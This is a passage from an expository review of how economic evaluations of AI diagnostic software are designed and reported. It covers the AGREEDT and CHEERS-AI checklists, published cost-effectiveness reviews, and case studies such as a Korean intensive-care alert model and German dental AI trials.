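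The **efficiency frontier** is the line through the three remaining options on a graph with QALYs on the horizontal axis and costs on the vertical axis. The slope of each segment is an ICER, and the rejected strategies lie above the line. Van der Pol and colleagues suggest that this graph may be easier to interpret than a table alone, and add that a frontier allows some conclusions without a threshold. Here, the hospital can rule out the repeat scan and the blood test alone, but it still needs a threshold to choose among the other three. The line shows only averages, so a strategy just above it might belong on it if the inputs were slightly different.

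### AGREEDT: a list of everything that might matter

Kip, IJzerman and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Alignment in the Reporting of Economic Evaluations of Diagnostic Tests*, tried to list every aspect of testing that could matter in an economic model. Their checklist, AGREEDT, has 44 items.

Kip and colleagues searched for recent model-based evaluations of tests and found 63. From these they collected 29 items that researchers had modelled or only mentioned, leaving out general ones, such as perspective, that other checklists already covered. After four outside experts from three continents reviewed the list, Kip and colleagues removed one item and added 15. A reviewer for the journal suggested one more. Half of the 16 additions split test performance into more specific measures.

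The items follow the patient's path through care in six groups. The examples in the table apply them to AI.

| Group | What it could include for an AI test |
|---|---|
| Time until the patient sees a health professional | Whether a test at a local clinic leads people to seek care sooner |
| Use of tests | Which patients have the test, and what other tests they have |
| Test performance and characteristics | Accuracy at the chosen operating point, and images the software can't read |
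| Decisions about care | Whether clinicians act on the software's result |
| Health outcomes and costs | What happens to patients after correct and incorrect results |
| Wider effects on society | Time that relatives spend on care and hospital visits |

Authors name the input and the source of the evidence for each item in the model, and explain why they left out any other item. In the running example, the model leaves out **incidental findings**, abnormalities that nobody was looking for. If the software led to follow-up of harmless abnormalities in 2% of patients, at £150 each, costs would rise by £30,000 and the net monetary benefit would fall from £308,250 to £278,250. The service would still be worth buying, so the analyst could reasonably leave incidental findings out and give this calculation as the reason.

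Few of the 63 evaluations considered the full range of issues. Fourteen of the 44 items were each missing from at least 75% of the evaluations. Only three evaluations mentioned the effect of incidental findings on further testing, and only three considered whether test results were consistent over time.

These figures don't show that the evaluations were wrong. Some items would have been irrelevant to a particular test, and journal articles have limited space. One researcher also made most of the judgements about what each paper covered. Still, when a paper doesn't mention an item, readers can't tell whether the authors rejected it for a good reason or never thought of it.

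Four of the checklist's topics are especially relevant to AI: failed or unclear results, incidental findings, the combined accuracy of several tests, and consistency over time. Consistency can matter greatly for software, as the earlier example of declining accuracy showed, although Kip and colleagues use it and test failures as examples of items that typically matter less than accuracy. That may be true of a blood test.

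### How British assessments measured up

In *Use of Decision Modelling in Economic Evaluations of Diagnostic Tests*, Yang, Abel and colleagues (2019) adapted existing checklists for decision models to suit diagnostic tests. They applied this appraisal tool to reports from the UK's National Institute for Health Research, which funds assessments of health technologies. Of 728 reports published between 2009 and 2018, 55 included a decision model of a diagnostic test.

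Most of the models (89%) had a clear question and perspective, and their structure usually reflected how patients receive care. But only half met the criterion on the choice of comparators, 32% accounted for correlation between tests used in sequence, and 20% used treatment effects that had been identified systematically. This last weakness is particularly serious because a test's value often depends more on the benefit of treatment than on small differences in accuracy.

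A summary by Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences, where Yang worked, describes some of these failings differently. It reports that half of the assessments did not *justify* their comparators and 80% did not *clearly report* their evidence on treatment effects. A poor comparator can make the result useless, whereas if the comparator is good but unexplained, the report needs only another sentence. The percentages therefore show where the problems were, but not how many results they affected.

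According to the summary, assuming independence also makes tests look more accurate than they are. This is usually true, but Snowsill's simulation, described earlier, includes an exception.

Kip and colleagues' point about limited space hardly applies to British assessment reports, which can run to hundreds of pages. Yang considered the models relatively high in quality overall, so evaluations in journal articles may well have more of these problems.

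### Gaps in the accuracy studies

Some economic models have gaps because the accuracy study did not collect the necessary data. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, propose eight additions to STARD 2015, the 30-item reporting checklist for accuracy studies. They based these on problems in 25 economic evaluations of tests.

Several additions concern what happens to patients after the test. In one evaluation of a breath test for asthma, the analysts had to ask experts how many years it would take to discover and correct a wrong diagnosis. Xie and colleagues also want accuracy studies to report any other diseases that patients with a negative result have. Models usually count people correctly cleared of one disease as healthy, but a breathless patient without asthma may have heart failure.

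Another addition is that researchers should report how an AI system's accuracy changes over time or, if they have no such data, discuss what the gap means for their results. Xie and colleagues give the example of a 2022 evaluation of AI for lung cancer screening, which assumed constant accuracy over 20 years. In the study that supplied the accuracy data, AI did better than radiologists at a first screen, but only about as well once radiologists could see a patient's earlier scans. Radiologists usually have those scans in repeat screening, so the evaluation may have overstated the benefit of AI.

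### Is there a consensus guideline for tests?

| Document | Purpose | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHEERS 2022, by Husereau and colleagues | Reporting any economic evaluation | 28 items | Consensus of a task force, after ratings by an expert panel |
| Recommendations by van der Pol and colleagues | Designing and reporting evaluations of tests | 8 recommendations | Opinion of five researchers, based on their reviews and experience |
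| AGREEDT, by Kip and colleagues | Reporting model-based evaluations of tests | 44 items | Literature review, revised with comments from four experts |
| Checklist by Yang and colleagues | Appraising models of tests | Earlier modelling checklists, adapted for tests | One research team's tool, tried out in a pilot |
| Proposal by Xie and colleagues | Reporting accuracy studies so that economic models can use them | 8 additions to STARD 2015 | Opinion of four researchers, based on a rapid review |

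Only CHEERS 2022 came from a formal consensus process, and it is not specific to tests. Snowsill wrote in 2023 that there were no consensus guidelines on how to conduct economic evaluations of diagnostic tests, and none seems to have appeared since.

There was also no sign in 2024 that a reporting guideline for economic evaluations of diagnostic tests was being developed. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, included three health economics projects in its list *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs*. These covered detailed costing, surveys of people's preferences, and climate. The network's entry for CHEERS 2022 by Husereau and colleagues listed two extensions, one for AI and one for studies that estimate the value of collecting more evidence.

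EQUATOR also lists the recommendations by van der Pol and colleagues as a reporting guideline, which may make them look more official than they are. The five researchers did not use a formal process such as a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds, but suggested their paper as a starting point for one. Their advice is mostly sensible, but it does not represent a consensus of the field, so an analyst with a good reason can depart from it.

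## What does the AI extension of CHEERS add?

Economic evaluations of AI have a consensus reporting guideline, although those of diagnostic tests do not. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) extends CHEERS 2022 to health interventions that use AI. The 38-item checklist, CHEERS-AI, keeps all 28 original items, adds notes on AI to eight of them, and adds ten new items.

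### How experts chose the items

NICE led the project, with funding from a European Union research programme. *Protocol for the development of an artificial intelligence extension* (Hawksworth, Elvidge and colleagues, 2023) gave four reasons for an extension. An AI system may improve with use, so its effect may change. The user is usually a clinician, who may or may not follow the system's advice. Few AI systems had gone through trials. Their performance also depends on the data used to train them, which adds uncertainty before any clinical study begins.

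Four members of a 17-person steering group read 41 published evaluations and listed 30 possible items, of which the group kept 26. The group invited 119 experts to rate these items from 1 to 9 and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. The three survey rounds drew 58, 42 and 31 replies. First-round respondents included 31 health economists and ten AI experts. Participants came from 17 countries, none in Africa or South America.

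The experts voted out no items. The steering group merged overlapping items, which left 18. Thirteen reached the required average score of 7 in the second round. The other five went to a third round, where the required average was 5, the midpoint of the scale. One item was still in dispute after that, and nine participants discussed it at a consensus meeting. They recommended dropping it because CHEERS 2022 already had an item on the choice of model, but the survey scores supported keeping it. The steering group compromised by turning it into a note on the existing item.

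All 26 topics were kept in some form, so the process was better at collecting ideas than at choosing between them. Elvidge and colleagues partly attribute this to the first round, in which many participants gave high scores to items they considered important but not specific to AI. The steering group clarified the instructions before the second round.

Thirteen patient advocates from EURORDIS, a European rare-disease organisation, then reviewed the checklist, which led to two small changes in wording. Finally, five members of the steering group tried it out on nine published evaluations.

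### The ten new items

| Item | What authors report | An error that readers could then spot |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1: User autonomy | Whether the AI directs care or leaves the decision to its user | The model uses the software's own accuracy although radiologists make the decisions |
| AI 2: Source of the effect | The studies behind the AI's estimated effect on outcomes | The effect is an assumption, or comes from the data used to train the software |
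| AI 3: Learning, as measured | For a system that learns in use, how learning changes its performance and how researchers measured this | Nobody has measured the claimed improvement |
| AI 4: Development | The training data, and how developers looked for errors and biases | The software learned from radiologists' old reports and copies their mistakes |
| AI 5: Validation | How researchers tested the software and its performance estimates | The test images came from the hospitals that supplied the training images |
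| AI 6: Health benefit | How the AI could improve health, directly or indirectly | A faster report counts as a health gain although treatment starts no earlier |
| AI 7: Population differences | Important differences between the training data and the studies of the AI's effect | The software has only been accurate in the kind of patient it was trained on |
| AI 8: Learning, as modelled | Assumptions about how learning will change performance | Accuracy rises every year in the model, without limit |
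| AI 9: Uncertainty | How far features of the AI make the cost-effectiveness result less certain | A result looks almost certain because the model ignores a possible loss of accuracy |
| AI 10: Implementation | What a health service needs in order to use the AI | The result assumes computer systems that most hospitals lack |

**User autonomy** determines which accuracy figures belong in the model. In the running example, the radiologist makes the decision, so an analyst who used the software's own accuracy would understate the service's value by almost half. In the Singapore mammography evaluation, filling in this item would probably have led Goh and colleagues to notice that their descriptions of AI alone conflicted.

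Authors can cite another document for the items on development and validation, such as a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, which developers use to report how they built and tested a prediction model. This saves space, but it is possible only if the developer has published the information. A health economist evaluating a commercial product may have no other way to learn what was in the training data.

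Weak validation can change the economic result considerably. In the running example, suppose tests on familiar images had overstated sensitivity with AI by three percentage points. Readers would then find 25 extra cases instead of 40, and the net monetary benefit would be £150,750, less than half the original estimate.

AI 7, the item on population differences, is easy to misread, because a difference is not necessarily a fault. If software works well on patients unlike those it was trained on, it is more likely to work in a third group too. A study whose patients closely match the training group provides little evidence about anyone else. AI 7 does not require the comparison that a buyer needs most, between the patients in the studies and the buyer's own, though authors may cover it when they discuss how widely the results apply.

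The **health benefit** item covers the steps from test result to treatment. In the LungIMPACT trial, for example, faster X-ray reports did not lead to significantly faster cancer diagnoses. An author explaining how faster reports improve health would have to say which later step they speed up.

### Longer items on comparators, costs and bias

An elaboration, the checklist's term for a note on an existing item, covers information that a diligent author might have reported anyway. The longest is on the **comparator item** (7), where authors now give eight details of the AI:

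- its intended purpose and level of risk under a regulatory or similar framework
- the AI technique
- whether it is locked or adaptive
- the version
- its purpose and possible effect on care
- who uses it, and how
- anything else it needs, such as staff training or patients' consent
- how it should improve on standard care

Authors give the same details for the comparator if it is also an AI system, for example when a hospital is deciding whether to replace one product with another.

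The version and the user probably matter most to an economist. Without the version number, readers can't tell whether the accuracy figures describe the product now on sale. The user matters because the same software can help some clinicians, such as the senior residents in Singapore, but not others. If the system is adaptive, readers also need to know whether the evaluation accounted for its changes or treated it as fixed.

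The technique is less informative. If two products have the same accuracy, price and failure rate, whether one uses a deep neural network doesn't affect their cost-effectiveness. But the technique does determine whether CHEERS-AI applies, because Elvidge and colleagues exclude traditional statistical methods from their definition of AI. A risk score from an ordinary regression therefore falls outside it, even if doctors use the score in the same way as an AI score.

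Under the **cost item** (14), authors report the purchase price, what it includes, and any further implementation and maintenance costs. Survey participants noted that some evaluations used exploratory prices and others left out the cost of the AI, although developers are unlikely to give such software away. Elvidge and colleagues also want to know how often the developer updates an adaptive algorithm and whether the price covers those updates.

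That detail can determine whether a hospital should buy the AI. The smaller hospital in an earlier section, with 2,000 scans a year and a flat £50,000 licence, had a net monetary benefit of £21,650. If updates and support cost another £25,000 a year, the net monetary benefit would fall to −£3,350.

Under CHEERS-AI, authors should also state whether their outcomes measure health, diagnostic accuracy or an aspect of the process, such as speed (item 11). They should justify any assumptions about the AI's effect (item 12) and explain whether the AI influenced their choice of economic model (item 16). The title should mention AI (item 1), and the abstract should state its purpose and technique (item 2).

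Finally, authors discuss **bias** in the AI and what it means for existing inequalities (item 26). An average result can hide such bias. Suppose a fifth of the patients in the running example belong to an ethnic group that was rare in the training data, and the software does not help readers find disease in them. If the disease is equally common in all groups, sensitivity must rise by ten percentage points in the other patients for the average gain to be eight. The hospital still finds 40 extra cases, and the net monetary benefit is still £308,250. But the underrepresented group gets none of the extra diagnoses and, if the false-alarm rate rises equally in all groups, 38 of the 190 extra false alarms.

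### Six items for the running example

The details in these entries are invented, apart from figures that appeared earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI 1: User autonomy | "The radiologist sees the software's marks while reading and makes the decision. The software never issues a result by itself." |
| AI 2: Source of the effect | "Sensitivity and specificity with AI (both 88%) come from a study in which 12 radiologists read 1,500 stored scans with and without the software. No study has followed patients through to treatment." |
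| AI 5: Validation | "The manufacturer tested version 2.1 on scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Used alone, it had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Its TRIPOD-AI checklist gives the details." |
| AI 6: Health benefit | "Indirect. Patients benefit only if a diagnosis leads to treatment. The model assumes that all 40 extra cases per 10,000 scans are treated and gain 0.5 QALYs each." |
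| AI 7: Population differences | "The training scans came from hospital inpatients, and the study scans from outpatients, 25% of whom had the disease. Neither set included the type of scanner used at this hospital, where 5% of patients have the disease." |
| AI 9: Uncertainty | "The main uncertainty is whether accuracy lasts. If sensitivity with AI falls by two percentage points a year, the net monetary benefit over five years is £491,250 instead of £1,541,250." |

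For AI 3 and AI 8, the authors would need only to write that the software is locked.

A hospital reading these entries would have good reason to doubt the 88% sensitivity. It comes from stored scans, which gave more favourable results for AI than routine screening did in the mammography research described earlier. Disease was also five times as common among the study patients as among the hospital's own. The service stops being worth its cost if sensitivity with AI falls below 82.1%, so the hospital could run a small trial before buying. The last sentence of the AI 7 entry goes beyond what the item requires, but it may be the most useful one in the table.

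### How well the checklist holds up

In the pilot, the testers found five items that none of the nine evaluations reported adequately. Elvidge and colleagues took this as a sign of poor reporting in the literature and made no substantive changes. They may be right, but an item can also go unreported because it is irrelevant or unclear. Nine evaluations are also too few to establish how rare adequate reporting is. If 28% of all evaluations reported an item adequately, about 5% of random samples of nine would still include none that did.

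The pilot was not very independent either. Its nine evaluations came from the same two literature reviews that had supplied ideas for the items. The testers found the checklist easy to use, as would be expected from members of the group that wrote it.

They also tested it only as reviewers of published papers, although its main intended users are economists writing up their own studies. A reviewer can mark an item as missing, but an author has to find the information or explain why it is unavailable. This may be much harder when the item concerns a commercial product's training data.

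Some survey participants reasonably said that several items could apply to any diagnostic test. A laboratory test also needs evidence of its effect on care, and it may need new equipment and training. Researchers evaluating a blood test could usefully use AI 2, AI 6 and AI 10. This overlap does little harm to CHEERS-AI, because researchers evaluating AI need to report the information whether or not it is unique to AI.

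A more serious weakness is that neither of the **learning items**, AI 3 and AI 8, covers performance drift in a locked system. Elvidge and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet observed a health AI becoming more effective by learning from data in use, and they included the two items to prepare for systems that might. An author evaluating a locked system can correctly answer "not applicable" to both without mentioning drift. AI 9 gives authors a place to discuss it, but they have to think of it themselves.

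CHEERS-AI also has no item for cases in which the software fails, or for the operating point, even though the version number does not identify the test without it. In *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025), Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues reviewed 18 evaluations with the new checklist in mind and noted that few had modelled algorithm errors, technical outages or images too poor to read. Authors could complete all 38 items and still leave these out. AGREEDT, the checklist for tests described in the previous section, covers failed results, so the two complement each other.

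### Who uses it

Reviewers have taken up CHEERS-AI faster than authors. None of the 18 evaluations in Leigh and colleagues' review mentioned it, although seven had used CHEERS, but most were published before the extension existed. Journals have not pushed hard for its use. In *Reporting standards for economic evaluations of artificial intelligence interventions*, an editorial in a leading technology assessment journal, Sagoo and Richardson encouraged authors to consider both checklists. They also noted that many journals had made the original CHEERS a condition of submission, which is a much stronger incentive.

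At least seven reviews from 2025 and 2026, including one by Leigh and colleagues, applied CHEERS-AI to published studies. Their searches ended between November 2024 and April 2025, less than a year after the checklist appeared. They can therefore show how well older studies meet the checklist, which the next section covers, but not whether CHEERS-AI has improved reporting. Testing that would require comparing papers from before and after 2024, ideally including some whose authors had to complete the checklist.

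The reviews also show how easily people misapply the learning items. Both items begin with "if" and don't apply to a locked system, which has no learning to model. *Economic Value of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, by Teali, Kolasa and colleagues, found that none of 34 evaluations had modelled learning over time and called this one of several substantial gaps. *A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, made a similar criticism of 17 studies of AI for cancer. Neither criticism holds if all the systems evaluated were locked.

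Scoring can penalise a paper for omitting items that don't apply to it. If a reviewer counted both learning items as missing, a paper about a locked system that met every other item would get 36 out of 38, or 95%. *The Health Economic Case for AI in Radiology* (Gregory, Zanca and colleagues) converted compliance into a mark out of 100. *Health economic evaluations of digital health technologies* (Campione, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) gave each study a percentage, after ChatGPT made the first assessment and one researcher checked it. Unlike Husereau and colleagues, Elvidge and colleagues say that grading by reviewers could be a beneficial secondary use of their checklist.

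von Gerich, Helenius and colleagues, in *Scoping review on the economic aspects of machine learning applications in healthcare*, also calculated percentages, but they separated the economic details from those about the AI. This is more useful than a single total, because it shows whether authors neglected the economics or the technology.

In *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues want authors to also report how close the AI is to routine use. They rated the systems in 117 studies on a nine-level scale of clinical readiness and placed 63% at level 4 or 5. Reporting readiness seems sensible because the price and accuracy of an unfinished product are partly guesses, and the version number does not show whether any hospital has used it.

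Elvidge and colleagues expected they might have to amend the checklist as AI developed. Campione and colleagues' review, published in July 2026, still used the original 38 items.

### Related checklists

CHEERS-AI is used late in a series of reports on the same product. Developers use **TRIPOD-AI** to report how they built and tested a model, which provides the information for AI 4 and AI 5. Researchers who run a randomised trial use **SPIRIT-AI** to report their plan and **CONSORT-AI** to report the results, and an economist can then cite the trial under AI 2. If the earlier reports are incomplete, the economist may be unable to fill the gaps.

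**PICOTS-ComTeC** is a framework for defining a digital health product before anyone evaluates it. A group within ISPOR developed it from a literature review and a Delphi survey (Zrubka, Champion and colleagues, 2025, *How The PICOTS-ComTeC Framework For Digital Health Interventions Can Be Useful*). PICOTS is an established list for framing a research question: population, intervention, comparator, outcome, timing and setting. ComTeC adds communication, technology and context.

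Leigh and colleagues also applied PICOTS-ComTeC to their 18 evaluations. It drew their attention to whether the AI could exchange data with patient records and imaging systems, and whether clinics had the IT capacity and trained staff to run it. Authors could report all of this under item 7 or AI 10 of CHEERS-AI, but those items are so broad that a sentence about staff training might seem enough. It is best to use PICOTS-ComTeC first, to decide what the intervention includes, and then CHEERS-AI to report the evaluation.

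Several other checklists cover AI as a research tool instead. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) describes ELEVATE-GenAI, ISPOR's reporting guideline for generative AI, and PALISADE, which NICE directs companies to if they use AI to produce evidence. It also proposes TRACE-HEOR, under which authors would disclose whether AI selected the evidence or wrote the code, and whether the recommendation would change without it. If analysts used a language model to collect the accuracy figures for the running example, they would use CHEERS-AI to report on the scan-reading software and one of these checklists to report on the language model.

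## What have published evaluations found, and how well are they reported?

Almost every published economic evaluation of AI in health care favours the AI. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* (Gao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 evaluations that covered people aged 50 and over. Of these, 21 reported that AI saved money, 17 that it was cost-effective, and two that it was poor value. The results may reflect AI's real value, but they could also reflect how researchers choose, design and publish their evaluations.

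### The first two reviews

In *Systematic Review of Health Economic Evaluations Focused on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Voets, Veltman and colleagues (2022) found just 20 evaluations from January 2016 to April 2021. Seventeen concluded that AI saved money. Eight were cost-minimisation analyses, and only three measured QALYs. The sample extends well beyond diagnosis and includes a robot pet for people with dementia and software for 3D-printing thumb splints.

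Of the 20 evaluations that Voets and colleagues reviewed, 14 gave no details of their analytical methods, 12 gave none about uncertainty, and 11 gave none about their model's assumptions. Some left out the cost of training doctors or updating the software. One, on the best time to discharge patients after surgery, had no comparator. The reviewers also rejected many articles that called an AI system cost-effective without an economic evaluation to support the claim.

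Their count of 17 may be too high. They list as dominant a British programme that uses AI to decide whom to screen for an irregular heartbeat, but it cost £4,847 to £5,544 per QALY, so it did not save money.

*Economic evaluations of artificial intelligence-based healthcare interventions* (Vithlani, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 more evaluations from the next 15 months. Eleven of these measured QALYs, so designs were improving. Thirteen found AI cost-effective or dominant, and only one found it poor value. Four of the 21 were about choosing or monitoring treatment.

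Vithlani and colleagues used NICE's appraisal checklist and found very serious limitations in six studies, potentially serious ones in 11 and minor ones in four. In many papers, they struggled to tell whether the analysis included a price for the AI, who would use it or how it would fit into care. Two of the reviewers, Elvidge and Hawksworth, went on to lead the development of CHEERS-AI, a reporting guideline that covers all three.

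### More recent reviews

*Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) covered 19 studies from 2020 to 2024 and also found mostly favourable results. However, 16 of the 19 studies in its summary table had already appeared in one of the two earlier reviews, so it does not independently confirm their findings. The 19 also include the rubric by Hendrix and colleagues described in an earlier section, which does not evaluate any product, and several studies that are not about diagnosis, such as one on managing patients' medicines and one on whether people take their tuberculosis drugs.

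El Arab and Al Moosa criticise many of the studies for leaving out infrastructure, integration and maintenance costs, and warn that the reported savings may therefore be too large. They also object to static models, which keep accuracy constant. They count seven of these in their results but refer to "most" studies in their discussion. They argue that static models overstate the value of AI by ignoring its ability to learn, but a static model understates the value of a system that improves with use, and overstates it only if accuracy declines.

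Gao and colleagues' review is more useful here because 32 of its 40 evaluations are about screening or diagnosis. According to its reference lists, 15 of these found savings, 16 found AI cost-effective and one did not. The exception is the Shanghai eye-screening study from the first section, where human graders cost so little that AI could save little money. The review's other unfavourable result was for the robot pet. *Economic Evaluations and Equity in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a smaller review limited to diagnostic imaging of the skin, brain and lungs, found that seven of eight evaluations favoured AI.

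Campione and colleagues reviewed 51 evaluations of digital health technologies, mostly phone apps and telemedicine. Only five covered digital diagnostics, so the review is mainly useful for its figures on reporting.

| Review | Evaluations | Years covered | Favourable to AI | Reporting score | Uses other than diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voets and colleagues | 20 | 2016–2021 | 17 | 66% on average | Robot pet, thumb splints, hospital readmissions |
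| Vithlani and colleagues | 21 | 2021–2022 | 13 | None given | Choosing and monitoring treatment |
| El Arab and Al Moosa | 19 | 2020–2024 | Most | 75% to 96% | Managing medicines, tuberculosis treatment |
| Gao and colleagues | 40 | 2018–2026 | 38 | 85 out of 100 on average | Care planning and monitoring (8 evaluations) |
| Campione and colleagues | 51 | 2020–2024 | Not counted | 72% on average | Apps, telemedicine and other digital care (46 evaluations) |

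### How complete is the reporting?

The scores in the table are not comparable across reviews, so their rise since 2021 does not show that reporting has improved. Voets and colleagues gave a Finnish study of prostate cancer 54% and a study of AI in colonoscopy 58%. El Arab and Al Moosa included both papers and gave no study less than 75%. They used the 2022 version of CHEERS, whereas Voets and colleagues used the 2013 version, but the newer version asks for more, so it should not have raised the scores. El Arab and Al Moosa must also have given at least 75% to the rubric by Hendrix and colleagues, even though it has no costs or results to report.

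The low score for AI studies in Campione and colleagues' review is also hard to interpret. They report an average reporting score of 71.8% across all 51 evaluations and 62.7% for the five that involved AI. Their table seems to contain six AI studies, and the 62.7% average fits six if one printed score, 53.63%, is a misprint for 52.63% (20 of 38 items). They scored the AI papers against CHEERS-AI, which most of those papers predate, and the others against the shorter CHEERS 2022. The nine-point gap therefore does not show that AI researchers report their work less carefully.

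Gao and colleagues used CHEQUE, an appraisal tool that gives more weight to important items and half marks for partial answers. The average score was about 85 out of 100 for both methods and reporting. Papers can evidently score well despite omissions, because the review also found that many left out details of costs, the price year or model assumptions, and that 21 of the 40 did not report validating the model, for example by checking its predictions against real outcomes.

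Campione and colleagues found that papers often lacked a description of the setting, an analysis plan and an analysis of differences between groups of patients. Only 20 of their 51 papers mentioned a reporting guideline, a similar share to the seven of 18 that Leigh and colleagues found for diabetic eye screening. For AI, the most damaging gaps are probably the ones Vithlani and colleagues noticed in reporting a system's price and who uses it, because readers cannot judge the result at all without that information.

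### Why are the results so favourable?

Some AI is probably good value. In Gao and colleagues' diagnostic studies, it typically cost no more than $20 per patient, and much of the saving came from replacing or assisting people who read images. Better studies often favour AI, including three of the four in which Vithlani and colleagues found only minor limitations. Researchers have also suggested several less flattering explanations for the favourable results, with varying evidence.

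Of the 32 diagnostic evaluations in Gao and colleagues' review, 31 relied mainly on models. According to the review's reference lists, 20 of the 21 evaluations without reported validation found that AI saved money, compared with only one of the other 19. This would suggest that unvalidated models are far more likely to predict savings, but the split is so nearly complete that the lists may contain an error. One of the 19, the robot-pet study, was a trial-based evaluation with no long-term model to validate.

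Only six of the 32 diagnostic evaluations used AI costs observed in practice. Most of the others took costs from publications, manufacturers or experts, or assumed them, and three set the cost at zero. However, five of the six with observed costs also favoured AI, and four of those found savings. *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, a Nigerian study, included the cost of implementation and still found that AI with portable X-rays detected more tuberculosis than asking about symptoms, at a lower cost per case. Unrealistic prices may exaggerate savings, but they don't seem to explain why nearly all the results are positive.

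The evidence on how accuracy figures from validation sets affect economic evaluations is mostly indirect. AI did better on stored mammograms than in routine screening, as earlier sections described, so a model that uses the figures from stored mammograms will overstate the benefit. None of the general reviews tested how often this happens, but one model of AI for lung cancer screening shows how much the choice of accuracy figures could matter. Vithlani and colleagues gave that model their worst rating, partly because plausible changes to specificity and price turned AI from dominant to not cost-effective. El Arab and Al Moosa cite the same model as an example of robust savings.

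Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring accuracy where they plan to use the system. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana* (Adusi-Poku, Idan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 701 patients at 23 health facilities. It compared the vendor's recommended cut-off of 51 with cut-offs of 56 and 68 based on local data.

In Vithlani and colleagues' review, all seven industry-funded studies found AI favourable or potentially so, as did 12 of the other 14. With so few studies, this difference could easily be due to chance. Industry funding may still influence results, but it can't be the main reason for the favourable findings if studies without it are nearly as positive.

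**Publication bias.** Researchers and journals may be less interested in publishing findings that a product is poor value, and developers may commission evaluations only of products they expect to do well. Gao and colleagues raise both possibilities but did not test for them. A proper test would compare the published evaluations with all those that researchers started, which is difficult when so few publish an analysis plan. Gao and colleagues also excluded technical reports, conference abstracts and preprints, which may contain some of the negative results.

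### A Korean model of AI in intensive care

The Korean study *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) shows how an assumption can determine a result even when the paper discloses it. The study evaluated VitalCare-Mortality Score, software that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying within six hours and alerts staff when the risk is high. The software gives a prognosis rather than a diagnosis, but as with a diagnostic test, any benefit depends on what staff do next.

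No trial had shown that the software saves lives. Lee and colleagues therefore borrowed an effect from studies of specialist intensive-care doctors and of remote monitoring by specialists, and assumed that a correct alert cuts a patient's risk of death by 15%. The software identifies 55.1% of the patients at high risk, so the risk of dying in intensive care becomes:

risk with AI = usual risk × (0.551 × 0.85 + 0.449) = usual risk × 0.917

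The model therefore assumes that the software prevents about 8% of deaths in intensive care. But specialist doctors also choose treatments and perform procedures, which an alert does not do.

The price was also an assumption. Korea has no fee for this kind of monitoring, so the developer, AITRICS, supplied an estimate of 1.2 million won (about $890) per admission. The model followed a population from age 19 until death and applied the software's cost and benefit whenever someone entered intensive care. On average, the software added 619 won in costs and 0.000074 QALYs per person, or about 8.4 million won per QALY, which is below the threshold of 40 million won.

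The health gain that Lee and colleagues call modest seems small mainly because they averaged it over the whole population, most of whom never enter intensive care in the model. Their sensitivity analysis implies a gain of about 0.17 QALYs per monitored admission, or two months of full health, which is a large benefit to assume for an alert.

According to Lee and colleagues, the software would remain cost-effective at a much higher price, up to about 6.5 million won per admission. They left out the cost of responding to false alarms, but by the same calculation this cost would have to exceed 5.3 million won per admission to reverse the result.

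The effect on deaths matters far more. By a rough calculation from Lee and colleagues' figures, the software must prevent about 1.5% of deaths in intensive care to be worth its cost, which corresponds to a correct alert reducing the risk of death by just under 3%. They tested reductions of 10% and 5%, and the software remained cost-effective at both. They did not report a scenario in which the software had no effect and the hospital still paid 1.2 million won per admission.

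Their main sensitivity analysis makes the effect look more certain than it is. When they varied one input at a time, they let the 15% reduction range only from 11% to 17%. That range reflects how precisely earlier researchers had measured the benefit of specialist doctors, not whether software can match it. With the effect limited to that range, the three most influential inputs were the software's sensitivity, its price and patients' quality of life after discharge.

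Lee and colleagues also report an 84% probability that AI is cost-effective. This probability depends on the standard deviations they chose for the model's inputs. They set almost all of them to one fifth of the input's value, which looks like a convention rather than an estimate from data.

Lee and colleagues are open about most of this. They completed the CHEERS-AI checklist, named the source of the price and stated that their results are not evidence that the software reduces deaths. Some authors are AITRICS employees, but the academic researchers built and ran the model. However, two of the published inputs are hard to reconcile. For patients aged 80 and over, the table gives a 71% monthly chance of dying in intensive care and a 32% chance of moving to a ward. These add up to 103%, which could make sense if the second figure applies only to survivors, but the paper does not say that it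 does.

### What happens when researchers use trial data

If favourable assumptions explain many of the results, evaluations based on trials should be less positive. The closest comparison is in dentistry. Sahoo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Economic evaluation of AI-based oral disease screening*, found four evaluations of AI for detecting tooth decay on X-rays, all set in German dental care. In three, researchers modelled what dentists would do with the results. In the fourth, researchers observed dentists' decisions in a randomised trial and modelled only the later consequences.

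| | Cost per patient with AI | Cost without AI | Years of tooth retention with AI | Years without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of decay between teeth | €298 | €322 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Model based on different amounts of training data | €378 | €419 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| Dental part of a model covering three specialties | €320 | €342 | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Randomised trial | €330 | €330 | 49 | 49 |

In all three models, AI saved money and preserved teeth for longer. In the trial, it did neither. Dentists with AI did find more decay, but they also treated it more invasively, which cancelled out the benefit. The first model in the table had favoured AI only on the condition that dentists treated early decay without fillings. (The trial's lower figure for tooth retention probably reflects older patients, so only the differences within each row are comparable.)

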